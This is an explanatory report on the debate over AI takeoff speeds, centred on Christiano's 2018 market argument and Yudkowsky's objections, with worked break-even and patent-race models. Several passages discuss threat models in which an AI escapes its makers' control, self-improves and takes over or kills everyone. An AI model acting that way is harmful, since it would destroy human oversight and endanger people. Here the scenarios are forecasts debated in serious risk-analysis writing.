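# The market argument that valuable AI capabilities arrive first in weaker versions

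## What the 2018 argument was about

In the debate over how advanced AI will arrive, the market argument is that companies will sell weaker versions of a very powerful AI system before that system exists. Investors can see that such a system would be enormously valuable, and a less capable version would also make money, so somebody builds the weaker version first. Mobile phones developed this way. The handsets of the 1980s weighed more than half a kilogram, had about half an hour of talk time and cost thousands of dollars, but business people still bought them. By the time cheap phones with cameras and web browsers arrived, mobile phones had already changed how many people worked.

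The argument goes back to *Takeoff speeds*, an essay Paul Christiano published on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. Christiano starts from the idea that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. So somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one. He thinks this weaker version would itself transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the powerful one would bring.

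He also wrote a short companion piece on Facebook, hoping to draw out people who disagreed, and copied it as *Arguments about fast takeoff* to LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. AI Impacts, a research project that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, published *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which credits him with "basically the same idea at the same time". Its author found none of the listed arguments for a sudden jump compelling, but knew that many people who had thought about the question expected one, and concluded that the list was probably missing something.

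In this report, "the strong system" means the AI system whose arrival is in question, one able to transform the economy or outdo humans at most intellectual work. A "weaker version" is an earlier system that does some of what the strong system does, but less well or at higher cost.

### Who was arguing

The 2018 argument continued one that began in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a blog reader, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). By his account, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines, steam engines led to railways, and after some decades the world was different, though nobody could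 name the day it changed. Yudkowsky expected the whole transition to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

Hanson also thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes his version of gradualism less relevant, and Alexander treats Christiano as his successor on that side of the debate. The term "gradualist" is relative, since Hanson expected the change to take decades while Christiano expects it to take years.

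Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran the OpenAI team that worked on aligning language models (getting them to try to do what people want). By 2021 he was at the Alignment Research Center. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay passage by passage and then argued with him directly. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is the fullest statement of the case against the essay's argument. Yudkowsky objects that investors may look in the wrong place, that the decisive step may be an idea that money cannot buy, and that a nearly complete system may be worth almost nothing. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher best known for a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, also took part in the exchange.

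In one of the passages that Yudkowsky picked out, Christiano gave a short version of the market argument. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would earn six months of absurd profits. Yudkowsky replied that this makes sense only if one has already assumed that none of the thresholds or runaway processes he believes in exist.

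### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. An older definition is the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, but as Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, both terms are vague. She prefers to measure takeoff by changes outside the laboratory, and uses the pace of progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. Christiano uses world output, the total of what the world economy produces.

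In a fast takeoff, the strong system arrives in a world that weaker versions have changed little. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. A doubling time of T years corresponds to a constant annual growth rate of 2^(1/T) − 1.

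| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The first row roughly describes the present, since Alexander puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow nearly seven times as fast as it does today, which is faster than in any ordinary boom. People on the slow side of this debate therefore predict an upheaval, followed by a bigger one.

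The word "complete" matters because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year stretch in which output also doubles, barring a slump in the other three years. If the four years didn't have to end before the doubling year began, a fast takeoff could also count as slow. Consider output that grows by 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 35 and 60 percent in successive years and then by 100 percent. In the four years before the doubling year, it multiplies by 1.13 × 1.20 × 1.35 × 1.60, or about 2.9, so the takeoff is slow, even though only seven years separate ordinary growth from the doubling year. If output instead grows by 3 percent a year for a long time, then by 30 percent in a single year, and then doubles the next year, it multiplies by only about 1.4 in the four years before the doubling year, so the takeoff is fast.

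In the essay Christiano described the fast scenario as growth that jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between. Yudkowsky said this was not his view, as he expects growth to stay near 5 percent until the AI kills everybody within seconds. But he accepted the test itself. He wrote that if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling, he will happily argue that no four-year doubling comes before it. The two men therefore disagree about something definite, but the disagreement is awkward to test because both expect the economy to keep growing at 3 percent until rather late.

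### Why "slow" misleads

People who hear that a forecaster expects a "slow takeoff" will probably think it means powerful AI is a long way off. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, made that mistake for a long time and later criticized the term in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Christiano's views added to the confusion because he expected both a longer wait and a smoother takeoff. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp" to "slow" and "fast", and fears that the older terms will lead policymakers to confuse how smoothly AI improves with how soon powerful AI arrives.

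Christiano had tried to prevent the misreading in a section of the 2018 essay titled "Slower takeoff means faster progress", which says that on his view AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. "Sooner" here is relative to when the strong system arrives. If it arrives in 2040 on either view, the economy may already be growing at 20 percent in 2037 under a slow takeoff, while under a fast one AI has not yet changed the economy much by then.

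Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He objected that the date of the strong system is not fixed, because it depends on the very things in dispute, and that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later than he does, counting from the present. He is right that Christiano's comparison treats the strong system's date as fixed without justification. But the comparison still holds as a claim about whether the transformed economy or the strong system comes first, and the market argument depends only on that order.

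Even people who favor the gradual view disagree about timing. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to make the process end sooner, because people would use AI to improve AI throughout, not only near the end. Cotra leans the other way. She thinks someone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for AI that can automate science.

The word "slow" is also misleading, because nobody in this debate expects a leisurely process. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano's best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that has doubled human productivity and AI that has made human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might say there was a good chance it would take only a month. Christiano added that his own estimate was probably on the long side among people who worry about alignment.

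Christiano reasoned that the cost of getting a given result out of an AI system falls by half in something like a year. While AI does little of the world's work, each halving hardly matters. Cheaper neural networks for self-driving cars, for example, do not make the cars much cheaper. Once AI does as much of the work as people do, another halving is like adding a second workforce. He gave Filan a deliberately crude model in which people and AI are interchangeable and total output is the sum of human output, which grows by a few percent a year, and AI output, which grows by about 100 percent a year.

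To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose people produce 100 units a year, growing at 3 percent, and AI produces 1 unit, doubling every year. Total output grows by about 4 percent in the first year, 24 percent in the sixth, and 52 percent in the eighth, just after AI has overtaken people. Output slightly more than doubles in the four years between the end of year three and the end of year seven, before it has doubled in any single year, so this example passes the test for a slow takeoff. Christiano granted that the model is very unrealistic. People and machines may need each other in ways that adding their outputs doesn't capture, and the rate of progress depends on how much money goes into research. He thought the curve would keep its general shape after such corrections, but described himself as "more hobbyist than expert" on such questions.

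A more elaborate model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives a similar result. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems less than a year later. Davidson also thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer. Alexander compares the takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

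People sometimes confuse the slow view with a third position. According to Cotra, most people who are unworried about AI risk expect no takeoff at all. They think AI that automates scientific research would speed things up modestly, or only keep growth from slowing. On the slow view, she says, the world would still go from automated science to something out of science fiction within years.

### The world before the strong system

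Christiano said that he and his opponents disagreed mainly about the years before a superintelligent AI exists, and not much about what happens afterward. He expected the strong system to emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and everyone is probably alarmed. On the fast view, the strong system arrives in a world much like the present one, and whoever builds it gains an overwhelming advantage.

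What people should do now depends heavily on whether takeoff is slow or fast. According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff gives clear warning. Researchers can test systems somewhat below human level and see how they behave, governments have time to get involved, and nobody needs to have every technical detail right in advance. But no single group is in charge, and the outcome depends on messy political and commercial competition, so the useful work is gaining the ability to steer governments and companies. A fast takeoff gives little warning. The technical work on making an AI safe has to be finished beforehand, without trial and error, and whichever group gets there first makes the decisions. Cotra applies the same distinction to current policy. A six-month lead in AI is decisive if it turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but otherwise it may not be. The case for slowing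 AI down likewise depends on how much change a year or two of delay would give people time to absorb.

Alexander ends his account with Raemon, who thinks Christiano's slow takeoff may be the more frightening of the two scenarios. Plans that assume today's strategic landscape will be out of date before anyone can carry them out, and crude systems could do catastrophic harm before the strong system appears. Yudkowsky doubts that warning would do much good. In 2021 he pointed to the Covid pandemic, which arrived in fairly predictable waves and to which governments, in his view, responded at their usual pace. He also wrote that even if somebody gets rich from a weaker version for six months before the end, everyone still dies. He thinks the interval before the strong system makes little difference to the outcome, whereas much of Christiano's case for caring about takeoff speed rests on the belief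 that what people learn and build during that interval can change the outcome.

The essay and its defenders don't claim certainty. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave nearly the same odds in 2022, with a 69 percent chance that the four-year doubling would come first, down about four points after the debate with Yudkowsky. In a small survey that asked people which side they leaned toward, from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median also moved toward Yudkowsky, from 5 to 7.

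## The argument premise by premise, with a worked model

Christiano attaches two conditions to his claim that somebody will build the slightly worse version first. Many people have to be trying, and the worse version has to be almost as good as the real thing. Written out in full for AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Investors know that the strong system would be enormously valuable.
2. Money and talent therefore pursue it.
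3. Somebody can build a slightly worse version earlier, or for less money.
4. That version is worth a good part of what the strong system is worth.
5. Whoever builds it puts it to use.

People who reject the argument usually accept some of these.

### What each premise claims

Hardly anyone in the debate doubts that investors will recognize the value of the strong system. Christiano considered whether it might emerge as a by-product of other work, and dismissed the possibility because he expects people to see the system coming and invest heavily. Yudkowsky says in Yudkowsky and Christiano that he never expected it to be a by-product either, since such a system is easier to build on purpose than by accident. But investors can know that the system would be valuable without knowing which line of research leads to it, and the two men disagree about whether investors will know which line that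 is.

The premise that money and talent pursue the goal also bears on whether one developer could suddenly jump ahead. Christiano thinks it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little. The two men discussed the board game Go as an example. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put a large team on a problem that had mostly occupied lone programmers, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. A newcomer with money can jump ahead like that in a neglected field. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected something more like trillions before the strong system appeared. He doubts that anyone could jump ahead in an industry that has already invested trillions, where rivals have had every reason to take the easy gains.

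Christiano's claim that a worse version of a technology is easier to make is a generalization from the historical record. He names nuclear weapons as the best counterexample. He says there were many bad cars well before there were usable ones, though he admits he doesn't know the case well.

A worse version might do everything the strong system does, but so slowly or expensively that few customers want it. Christiano relies on this when he answers people who expect an abrupt change once AI becomes "universal", meaning that it can learn any task given enough time. He argues that if universality is so useful, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be poor ones. Yudkowsky found this plausible but denied that it shows the change will be gradual, because a poor universal system might become a very good one soon after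 its owners give it a hundred times more computing power.

Most of Yudkowsky's criticism concerns the premise about value. He argues that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 ideas in a later one need not be 95 percent as intelligent, and that even if it were, it might not have 95 percent of the effect. The step from technology to intelligence and the step from intelligence to results in the world can each be very uneven. He sketched several ways in which a precursor with 95 percent of the code could have almost none of the impact, and insisted that his case does not depend on any particular one. He is right as a matter of logic, since one possible counterexample shows that an inference is invalid. But Christiano is describing what usually happens, so to refute him Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that AI will be an exception.

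The argument assumes that builders put the weaker version to use, a premise that is easy to overlook because companies normally sell what they make. Yudkowsky, however, expects the decisive system to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on the market. He expects its makers to lose control of it while they are still thinking about commercial applications.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

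The weak conclusion of the argument is that a worse version of the strong system exists before the strong system does. The strong conclusion is that this worse version affects the world nearly as much, and does so years earlier. A slow takeoff requires something close to the strong conclusion.

The weak conclusion needs only the premise that somebody can build a worse version earlier. Engineers nearly always have a half-working prototype before a working one, and nobody has to invest in the prototype, buy it or use it for the conclusion to hold. Yudkowsky accepts the weak conclusion. He writes that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back over the development history and point to systems that foreshadowed the last one. He was willing to count GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as one of these systems, but observed that it was not transforming society.

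The strong conclusion needs all five premises. If only one team is trying, the weaker version may be something that team built a week earlier and nobody outside saw. Even if other companies build a weaker version they can sell, it will change little if customers find it nearly useless or the companies don't release it.

The strong conclusion also depends on how much earlier the weaker version arrives, which none of the premises establishes. Christiano argues that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky complains that readers take this to mean five years before, when nothing in the argument rules out five days. Deriving a length of time from the premises requires knowing how quickly cost and value fall as quality falls.

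### Half the money, six months earlier

Christiano's fundraising example uses all five premises. In it, half the money needed for an AI able to take over the world would have paid for a merely transformative AI six months earlier. If the more powerful AI costs $10 billion, the earlier one cost $5 billion.

The investors must recover their $5 billion before the better system displaces theirs. To do that in six months, they need profits of about $830 million a month after running costs, an annual rate of $10 billion. If they think the training has an even chance of working, a success has to earn $10 billion within the six months to make up for the failures.

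Few products have ever earned money that fast, but a product that transforms the world would also be unusual. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. A system that raised output by 1 percent would add at least $500 billion in six months, and its owner would need to keep only 1 percent of that. This is why Christiano speaks of "absurd profits" and treats the decision to invest as obvious.

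He applies the same reasoning to military power. If an AI would give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, then someone could have built an AI earlier, for less money, that gave a fairly large advantage, and used it to take the latecomer's property. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes everyone can control the most powerful systems they can build. The AI he fears gets its advantage from runaway self-improvement, and he sees no reason why the AI of six months earlier should have gone through 95 percent of that process.

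He was more accommodating about revenue, and even imagined how a primitive version might earn a lot of it. In his example, somebody deploys superhuman translation for six months, and a great many people would pay for it, though it does not double world output.

Given that concession, the funding example proves little by itself. Investors care whether the weaker version repays them, but the strong conclusion is about its effect on the world. A good translation service might well earn back $5 billion without transforming anything.

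### A model of when the weaker version pays

The following model is this report's own illustration. Let q be a system's quality, with q = 1 for the strong system and q = 1/2 for one half as good. The builder can earn V·q^a from a system of quality q, where V is what the strong system would earn and the exponent a determines how sharply earnings drop as quality drops.

Building the system costs C·q^b·2^(−t/h), where t is the number of years from now and C is what the strong system would cost today. The exponent b determines how sharply cost falls as quality falls. The last factor halves the cost of every system every h years. Christiano's guess that the cost of a given result halves in about a year corresponds to h = 1.

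A system breaks even when its earnings equal its cost:

V·q^a = C·q^b·2^(−t/h)

Multiplying both sides by 2^(t/h) and dividing by V·q^a gives

2^(t/h) = (C/V)·q^(b−a)

and taking logarithms to base 2 and multiplying by h gives the break-even date:

t = h·log2(C/V) + h·(b−a)·log2(q)

For the strong system, q is 1 and log2(q) is 0, so the first term alone is the date at which it pays. The second term is the number of years to add to that date for a weaker version. A weaker version has q below 1, which makes log2(q) negative, so it pays earlier only if b is larger than a.

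Suppose the strong system would earn $100 billion and cost $1,600 billion today, so that C/V = 16. Let h = 1 and b = 4. The strong system then breaks even in year 4, after its cost has halved four times. A half-quality version costs one sixteenth as much, or $100 billion today. When it breaks even depends on what it can earn.

| Exponent on value | Half-quality version earns | It breaks even in | Strong system breaks even in |
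|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | $50 billion | year 1 | year 4 |
| a = 4 | $6.25 billion | year 4 | year 4 |
| a = 6 | $1.6 billion | year 6 | year 4 |

The weaker version is sixteen times cheaper in every row, but building it before the strong system makes commercial sense only in the first. In the last row, it would not become profitable until two years after the strong system had made it pointless. For the weaker version to come first, cost has to rise faster with quality than value does, so it isn't enough for that version to be easier to build.

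The result doesn't depend on how we measure an AI system's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody knows how to do. If a weaker version is worth a share s of what the strong system is worth, it breaks even h·(b/a − 1)·log2(1/s) years earlier. Only the ratio of b to a matters, and cost rises as value to the power b/a. In the first row of the table, that ratio is 4. If h = 1, a version worth half as much as the strong system then breaks even three years earlier, one worth 80 percent as much just under a year earlier, and one worth 90 percent as much five and a half months earlier.

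The two halves of the strong conclusion are therefore in tension, because the closer a weaker version comes to the strong system in value, the less time separates their arrivals. For a version with 80 percent of the value to arrive two years earlier, cost would have to rise roughly as the seventh power of value.

The lead also shrinks in proportion to h. If costs halve every three months, a three-year lead becomes nine months. Something like this may well happen when the lead matters most, because Christiano himself expects AI to speed up AI research. In the 2021 exchange he describes AI that makes the whole field move twice as fast, then perhaps twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that. The market argument would still give the right order of events, but people would have less and less time between them.

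### What the exponents might be

In his report on takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, Tom Davidson's best guess is that AI that can perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" to train as AI that can perform 20 percent of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. If earnings are proportional to the share of tasks and cost is proportional to effective compute, earnings rise fivefold while cost rises 10,000-fold, so b/a is log(10,000)/log(5), or about 5.7.

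This is well above 1, which favors Christiano. If cost halves once a year, as the model assumes, the system that does a fifth of the work would break even 11 years before the system that does all of it. Davidson expects a gap of about three years. For effective compute to grow 10,000-fold in three years, it has to multiply by about 20 every year, which requires much more than the model's yearly halving of cost.

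The estimate is a guess about systems that do not exist, and the step from tasks to earnings is also uncertain. An AI that does a fifth of the tasks in an office may save much less than a fifth of the wages if someone still has to be there to do the rest. But the ratio would remain above 1 even if value rose a thousandfold between the two systems instead of fivefold, because cost would still have risen by a factor ten times as large.

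Christiano's funding example requires somewhat more than b > a. If costs halve every year, a weaker system that cost $5 billion six months ago would cost about $3.5 billion today, or 35 percent as much as the strong one. If the strong system is only just worth its $10 billion, the weaker one must be worth $5 billion to repay its investors. In the model, this requires b to be at least 1.5 times a. With b = 4, the weaker system is worth $7.7 billion if a = 1, so the investors profit, but only $3.5 billion if a = 4, so they lose money.

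These calculations treat earnings as a single sum, but the weaker version earns only until the strong system displaces it. In the first row of the table, the half-quality version could earn $50 billion in all, and the strong system arrives in year 4. If the $50 billion comes in evenly over three years, a builder who starts selling in year 1 collects it all and breaks even, as before. If it takes four years to come in, the builder has to wait until year 2, when the system costs $25 billion and can earn $25 billion in the two years left. If it takes five years, the weaker version never breaks even. In year 2 it costs $25 billion and can still earn $20 billion, and in year 3 it costs $12.5 billion and can still earn $10 billion. The argument can therefore fail if customers are slow to buy, even when cost rises much faster than value.

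The model leaves out some of the most important objections. A power of q changes gradually, so it cannot represent a system that is worth nothing below some level of quality and a great deal above it. The model also assumes that every system can be built at some price, which is false if the strong system depends on an idea that nobody has had.

### Why rivals build as soon as it pays

The "absurd profits" in Christiano's example create a difficulty for it. Suppose the strong system costs $10 billion and is worth $1 trillion. Almost any weaker version would have been a good investment at $5 billion, since it would need to be worth only half a percent as much as the strong one. But if costs halve every year, the strong system would have cost $1 trillion between six and seven years ago and would have been profitable to build ever since. If nobody built it during those years, either nobody could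 raise the money or nobody knew how to build it.

Christiano thinks bargains of that size are very unlikely. In the 2021 conversations he said that the crazy part of Yudkowsky's stories is someone spending $1 billion and then taking in $100 billion a year. He thinks other people would have seen the opportunity and spent more, sooner, until most of the surplus was gone. But a company has no obvious reason to build on the break-even date, when it would make no profit.

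A company without rivals would wait. Suppose one company has the exclusive right to build the strong system in the example above and discounts future profits by 10 percent a year. In year 4 the system costs $100 billion and earns $100 billion, so there is no profit. In year 5 the cost falls to $50 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion, and by year 7 the profit is $87.5 billion. After that, the remaining cost is so small that waiting another year saves less than the company loses by getting its profit later, so it builds in about year 7.

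Now suppose a second company has the same knowledge, and whoever builds first takes the whole market. If the first company plans to build in year 7, the second can build in year 6 and make $75 billion. The first can preempt it by building in year 5 and make $50 billion. The two keep choosing earlier dates until they reach year 4, when building yields no profit.

The economist Yoram Barzel gave the classic treatment of this problem in *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968). In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, the legal scholar Edmund Kitch credits that essay with prompting his own theory of patents. He explains its central comparison, which is that technological information resembles a fishery, a public road or a pool of oil because nobody has exclusive control of it. People empty a fishery too quickly because whoever catches a fish first keeps it, and they likewise use an idea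 too soon if the first user keeps the reward. Barzel suggested that governments could grant or auction exclusive claims to develop a technology, so that the owner could wait for the best date without losing the reward to a rival.

Later writers disagree about how harmful the rush is. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that firms may patent too early because they fear that a competitor will get there first, which cuts research short and hinders the best development of the innovation. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, sees a benefit, since a race reduces what the eventual monopolist can extract and leaves consumers with more. The market argument depends only on the rush taking place. With enough rivals, somebody builds each system at roughly the time it first becomes profitable, so systems arrive in the order of their break-even dates in the model. Neither has to hold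 if only one company is in the field, because it might hold back a profitable weaker version for years or never make one.

Competition does not always eliminate the profit in this way. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini study two firms that each choose when to stop developing a new product and start selling it. They show that in some cases one firm enters early with a low-quality product, while the other keeps developing, enters later with a better one and makes more money. In these cases the firms do not waste monopoly profit by racing to enter first. Barzel's conclusion about timing fails in such a market, but the weaker version still arrives first, because one firm prefers to sell a poor product without competitors for a while. An AI company confident of building something much better might reasonably leave the early market to another company.

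### Metrics that many people work to improve

A reader commenting on the 2021 debate restated the argument without mentioning prices. According to this reader, people on Christiano's side predict that a metric will grow fairly continuously if people put a lot of effort into improving it and that effort follows a steady trend. The more effort people put in, the more reliably this should hold, but the prediction doesn't cover every straight line on a graph. Christiano's side also predicts that people will put a lot of effort into making AI intelligent, powerful and able to automate AI research before any AI can take an action that decides the world's future.

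Judging how smooth a metric is requires a measure of jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. If a score has risen by 10 points a year and then rises by 100 at once, the jump equals ten years of past progress.

Effort makes jumps rarer because it produces more discoveries, and the total of many discoveries varies proportionally less from year to year. Suppose a field's yearly progress is the sum of separate, equally important discoveries. If the field averages one discovery a year, more than a third of years have none, while about one in twelve has three or more. If it averages a hundred, nearly every year has between 80 and 120, and the graph looks smooth. Progress is this smooth only if no single discovery matters as much as all the others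 together.

The restatement also explains Christiano's answer to the case Yudkowsky considers most important, the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are very similar, but only humans build power stations. Christiano answers that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for technological ability. A quantity nobody is trying to increase can change suddenly as a by-product of something else. Scott Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, which could not have happened if anybody there had cared about profit. AI developers do care about usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise more steadily.

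Yudkowsky accepts that the difference in aims should change the shape of the curve, but he doesn't think it invalidates the example. Natural selection made a small change to an ape brain, and the result could do a huge range of things it had not been selected to do. Such designs are therefore possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI researchers might stumble on one too. His colleague Rob Bensinger raised a related doubt in "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", a transcript of a later conversation. He said that whether an undiscovered algorithm could do science as well as people can, without enormous amounts of computing, is a fact about the physical world, and he did not see how the observation that most innovations have little impact could settle it.

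The history of technology gives the restatement some support. AI Impacts examined 38 trends for sudden progress and found ten events that produced large and robust jumps. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. Most of the jumps were in features that are good to have but capture little of what makes a technology valuable. For example, the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, threw its shells more than 40 kilometres into the air, six times higher than anything people had launched before. It was not much use as a weapon, and although armies were trying very hard to win the war, they did not need shells to go that high for its own sake.

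Two readers of the 2021 debate also offered possible counterexamples. One pointed to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as a great leap in how far a rocket could deliver a payload, even though two superpowers were working hard to increase that distance. The other was willing to bet that the lifespan researchers can achieve in mice will jump at some point, despite all the work on ageing. That reader thought the main diseases of old age share a cause, and that fixing it would fix them all together, much as finding the core of intelligence would improve many abilities together.

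Smooth graphs of progress in AI itself are weaker evidence than they look. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gives the example of batch normalization, a technique that made neural networks much easier to train and still matters a great deal to modern ones. The paper that introduced it improved the best error rate on a standard image-recognition test only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent, probably because the researchers needed to beat the record to publish and stopped once they had. A company with billions of dollars at stake would have kept going, but when researchers stop at the record, a large advance looks small on the graph.

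The prediction that people will work hard on the right metrics rests on different evidence from the prediction that such metrics improve smoothly. The reader who restated the argument based the first prediction on what AI researchers were already trying to do and on how far AI then seemed from being able to decide the world's future. That prediction can fail even if effort always makes progress smooth. If most of the money went into the wrong kind of system, those systems' scores could climb steadily until a small group working on something else overtook them.

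## Whether investors find the path to the valuable system

Investors who want the strong system still have to work out which research leads to it. Research is much harder to price than shares, so they may not fund the right projects early.

### Why research is a harder case

Economists call a market efficient when prices reflect what people know, so that nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on known facts. A few well-informed investors can correct a share's price even if the others don't understand the company. If the share costs $10 and the informed investors think it is worth $15, they buy until the price is near $15. If they think it is worth $5, they can borrow shares and sell them, which pushes the price down.

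A line of research has no price that outsiders can correct in this way. Few people can judge whether a field is neglecting a good idea or wasting money on a bad one. Someone who thinks a good idea is being neglected has to hire researchers, buy equipment and wait, perhaps for years, and there is usually no way to bet against an idea that seems bad.

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why he expected competitive markets to spend too little on research. Nobody knows in advance what a project will produce, and inventors can't fully insure themselves against failure. An inventor who wants to sell an idea also has to explain it before a buyer can judge it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. William Nordhaus later estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep about 2.2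 percent of the total gain from innovation, with most of the rest going to consumers.

Underspending of this kind delays progress, but it need not change the order in which systems arrive. In the model of break-even dates, let V now stand for the whole benefit to society, and let the builder keep only a share f of it. This moves the break-even date later by h·log2(1/f). If costs halve every year and f is 2.2 percent, the delay is five and a half years. If all builders keep the same share, their delays are equal and the weaker version still comes first.

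The order can change if the two systems' owners keep different shares of the benefit. In the earlier example, the half-quality version breaks even in year 1 and the strong system in year 4. If the builder of the weaker version keeps only 2.2 percent of the benefit while the owner of the strong system keeps everything, the weaker version doesn't break even until six and a half years from now, and the strong system comes first. Those shares are extreme, but a difference in that direction is plausible, because many companies can compete to sell a mediocre product, whereas a system that outdoes everyone might let its owner keep most of the gain. Yudkowsky raised part of this problem in 2021, when he and Christiano were looking for a bet about Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. He pointed out that if several companies sell such a tool, they may earn much less than the value they produce.

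### A world without secrets

The day after that exchange, Yudkowsky added a broader objection, which he took from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel calls something a "secret" if people could know it but few know or believe it, and he thinks innovators need to believe that secrets exist. He blames part of the slowdown in physical technology on a culture that stopped believing in them. Yudkowsky called Christiano's picture of AI "perfectly anti-Thielian", meaning that in this picture the route to the strong system contains no secrets.

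In this picture, as he described it, many powerful organizations know the route and how profitable it will be, and they have acted on that knowledge as early as possible. Every profitable line of research that anybody knows about already has several backers. He has written fiction set in a world like that, and says we don't live in it.

Yudkowsky also asked, as a test, whether somebody could spend $1 billion on computing for the true path before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. He said Christiano's view implies that this can't happen. Christiano had more or less accepted this the night before, when Yudkowsky asked him whether the system that ends the world must be a plain example of a technology already earning trillions, and not something on a "weird outskirt" where a billion-dollar project could have no serious rivals. Christiano agreed with that as a prediction, though he thought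 they could make it more precise.

A tenfold lead in spending puts a project more years ahead when spending normally grows slowly. If spending on a line of research normally doubles every year, it takes 3.3 years to grow from $100 million to $1 billion, so a project that spends $1 billion while its rivals spend $100 million is 3.3 years ahead of their budgets. If spending normally grows tenfold a year, the same lead puts it only one year ahead.

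Passing the test would not quite refute the market argument. The company that spends $1 billion may have spent $100 million two years earlier and sold the result, in which case a weaker version did come first. The argument fails only if investment jumps suddenly. Yudkowsky described how that might happen in his comments on the 2018 essay. In his scenario, a slightly worse AI may well exist, but the better one produces the exciting result that persuades a board to put $100 million into scaling the technology up.

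He thinks the first route to the strong system could extend an approach that has already made some people rich and is now full of competitors, or could even be found in the middle of the gold rush, so he does not claim that AI must contain a secret. That sounds to him a little less like the history of technology he knows, although he admits that historians may prefer the more interesting cases. He rejects treating the crowded approach as the default. He also doubts that competition removes every lead. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and Intel before it each had an advantage that nobody shared, even though their competitors were investing billions.

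Yudkowsky describes a stronger assumption than Christiano's argument needs. The market argument can hold even if there are many secrets, as long as none is worth far more than it costs to exploit. Christiano doubts that secrets that profitable exist, but he isn't surprised when a project returns ten times its cost if people singled it out because it worked.

### Late reactions in financial markets

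Yudkowsky used share prices to argue that even good markets miss things. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the transcript of conversations on 20 and 21 September 2021, opens while markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer. Yudkowsky had been reading about Evergrande several weeks earlier, and he thought markets should have reacted sooner, as they should have to Covid and, before that, to the trouble in the mortgage market. Financial markets have far more participants than the car or chip industries, let alone AI, and are much easier to enter. He asked why wise investment should force the economic effects of AI to come early and smoothly if even financial markets still swing late and wildly.

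Christiano replied that the market had fallen 1.5 percent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. He did not state a conclusion. Yudkowsky agreed that a 2 percent move is close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

Evergrande is a weak example in any case. In an efficient market, prices jump when news arrives rather than declining smoothly, because traders who foresaw a month of falling prices would sell immediately. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this objection and argued that the market should at least have reacted earlier. But investors can know about a company's debts without knowing that it will fail, and its share price can already reflect that risk before the failure happens.

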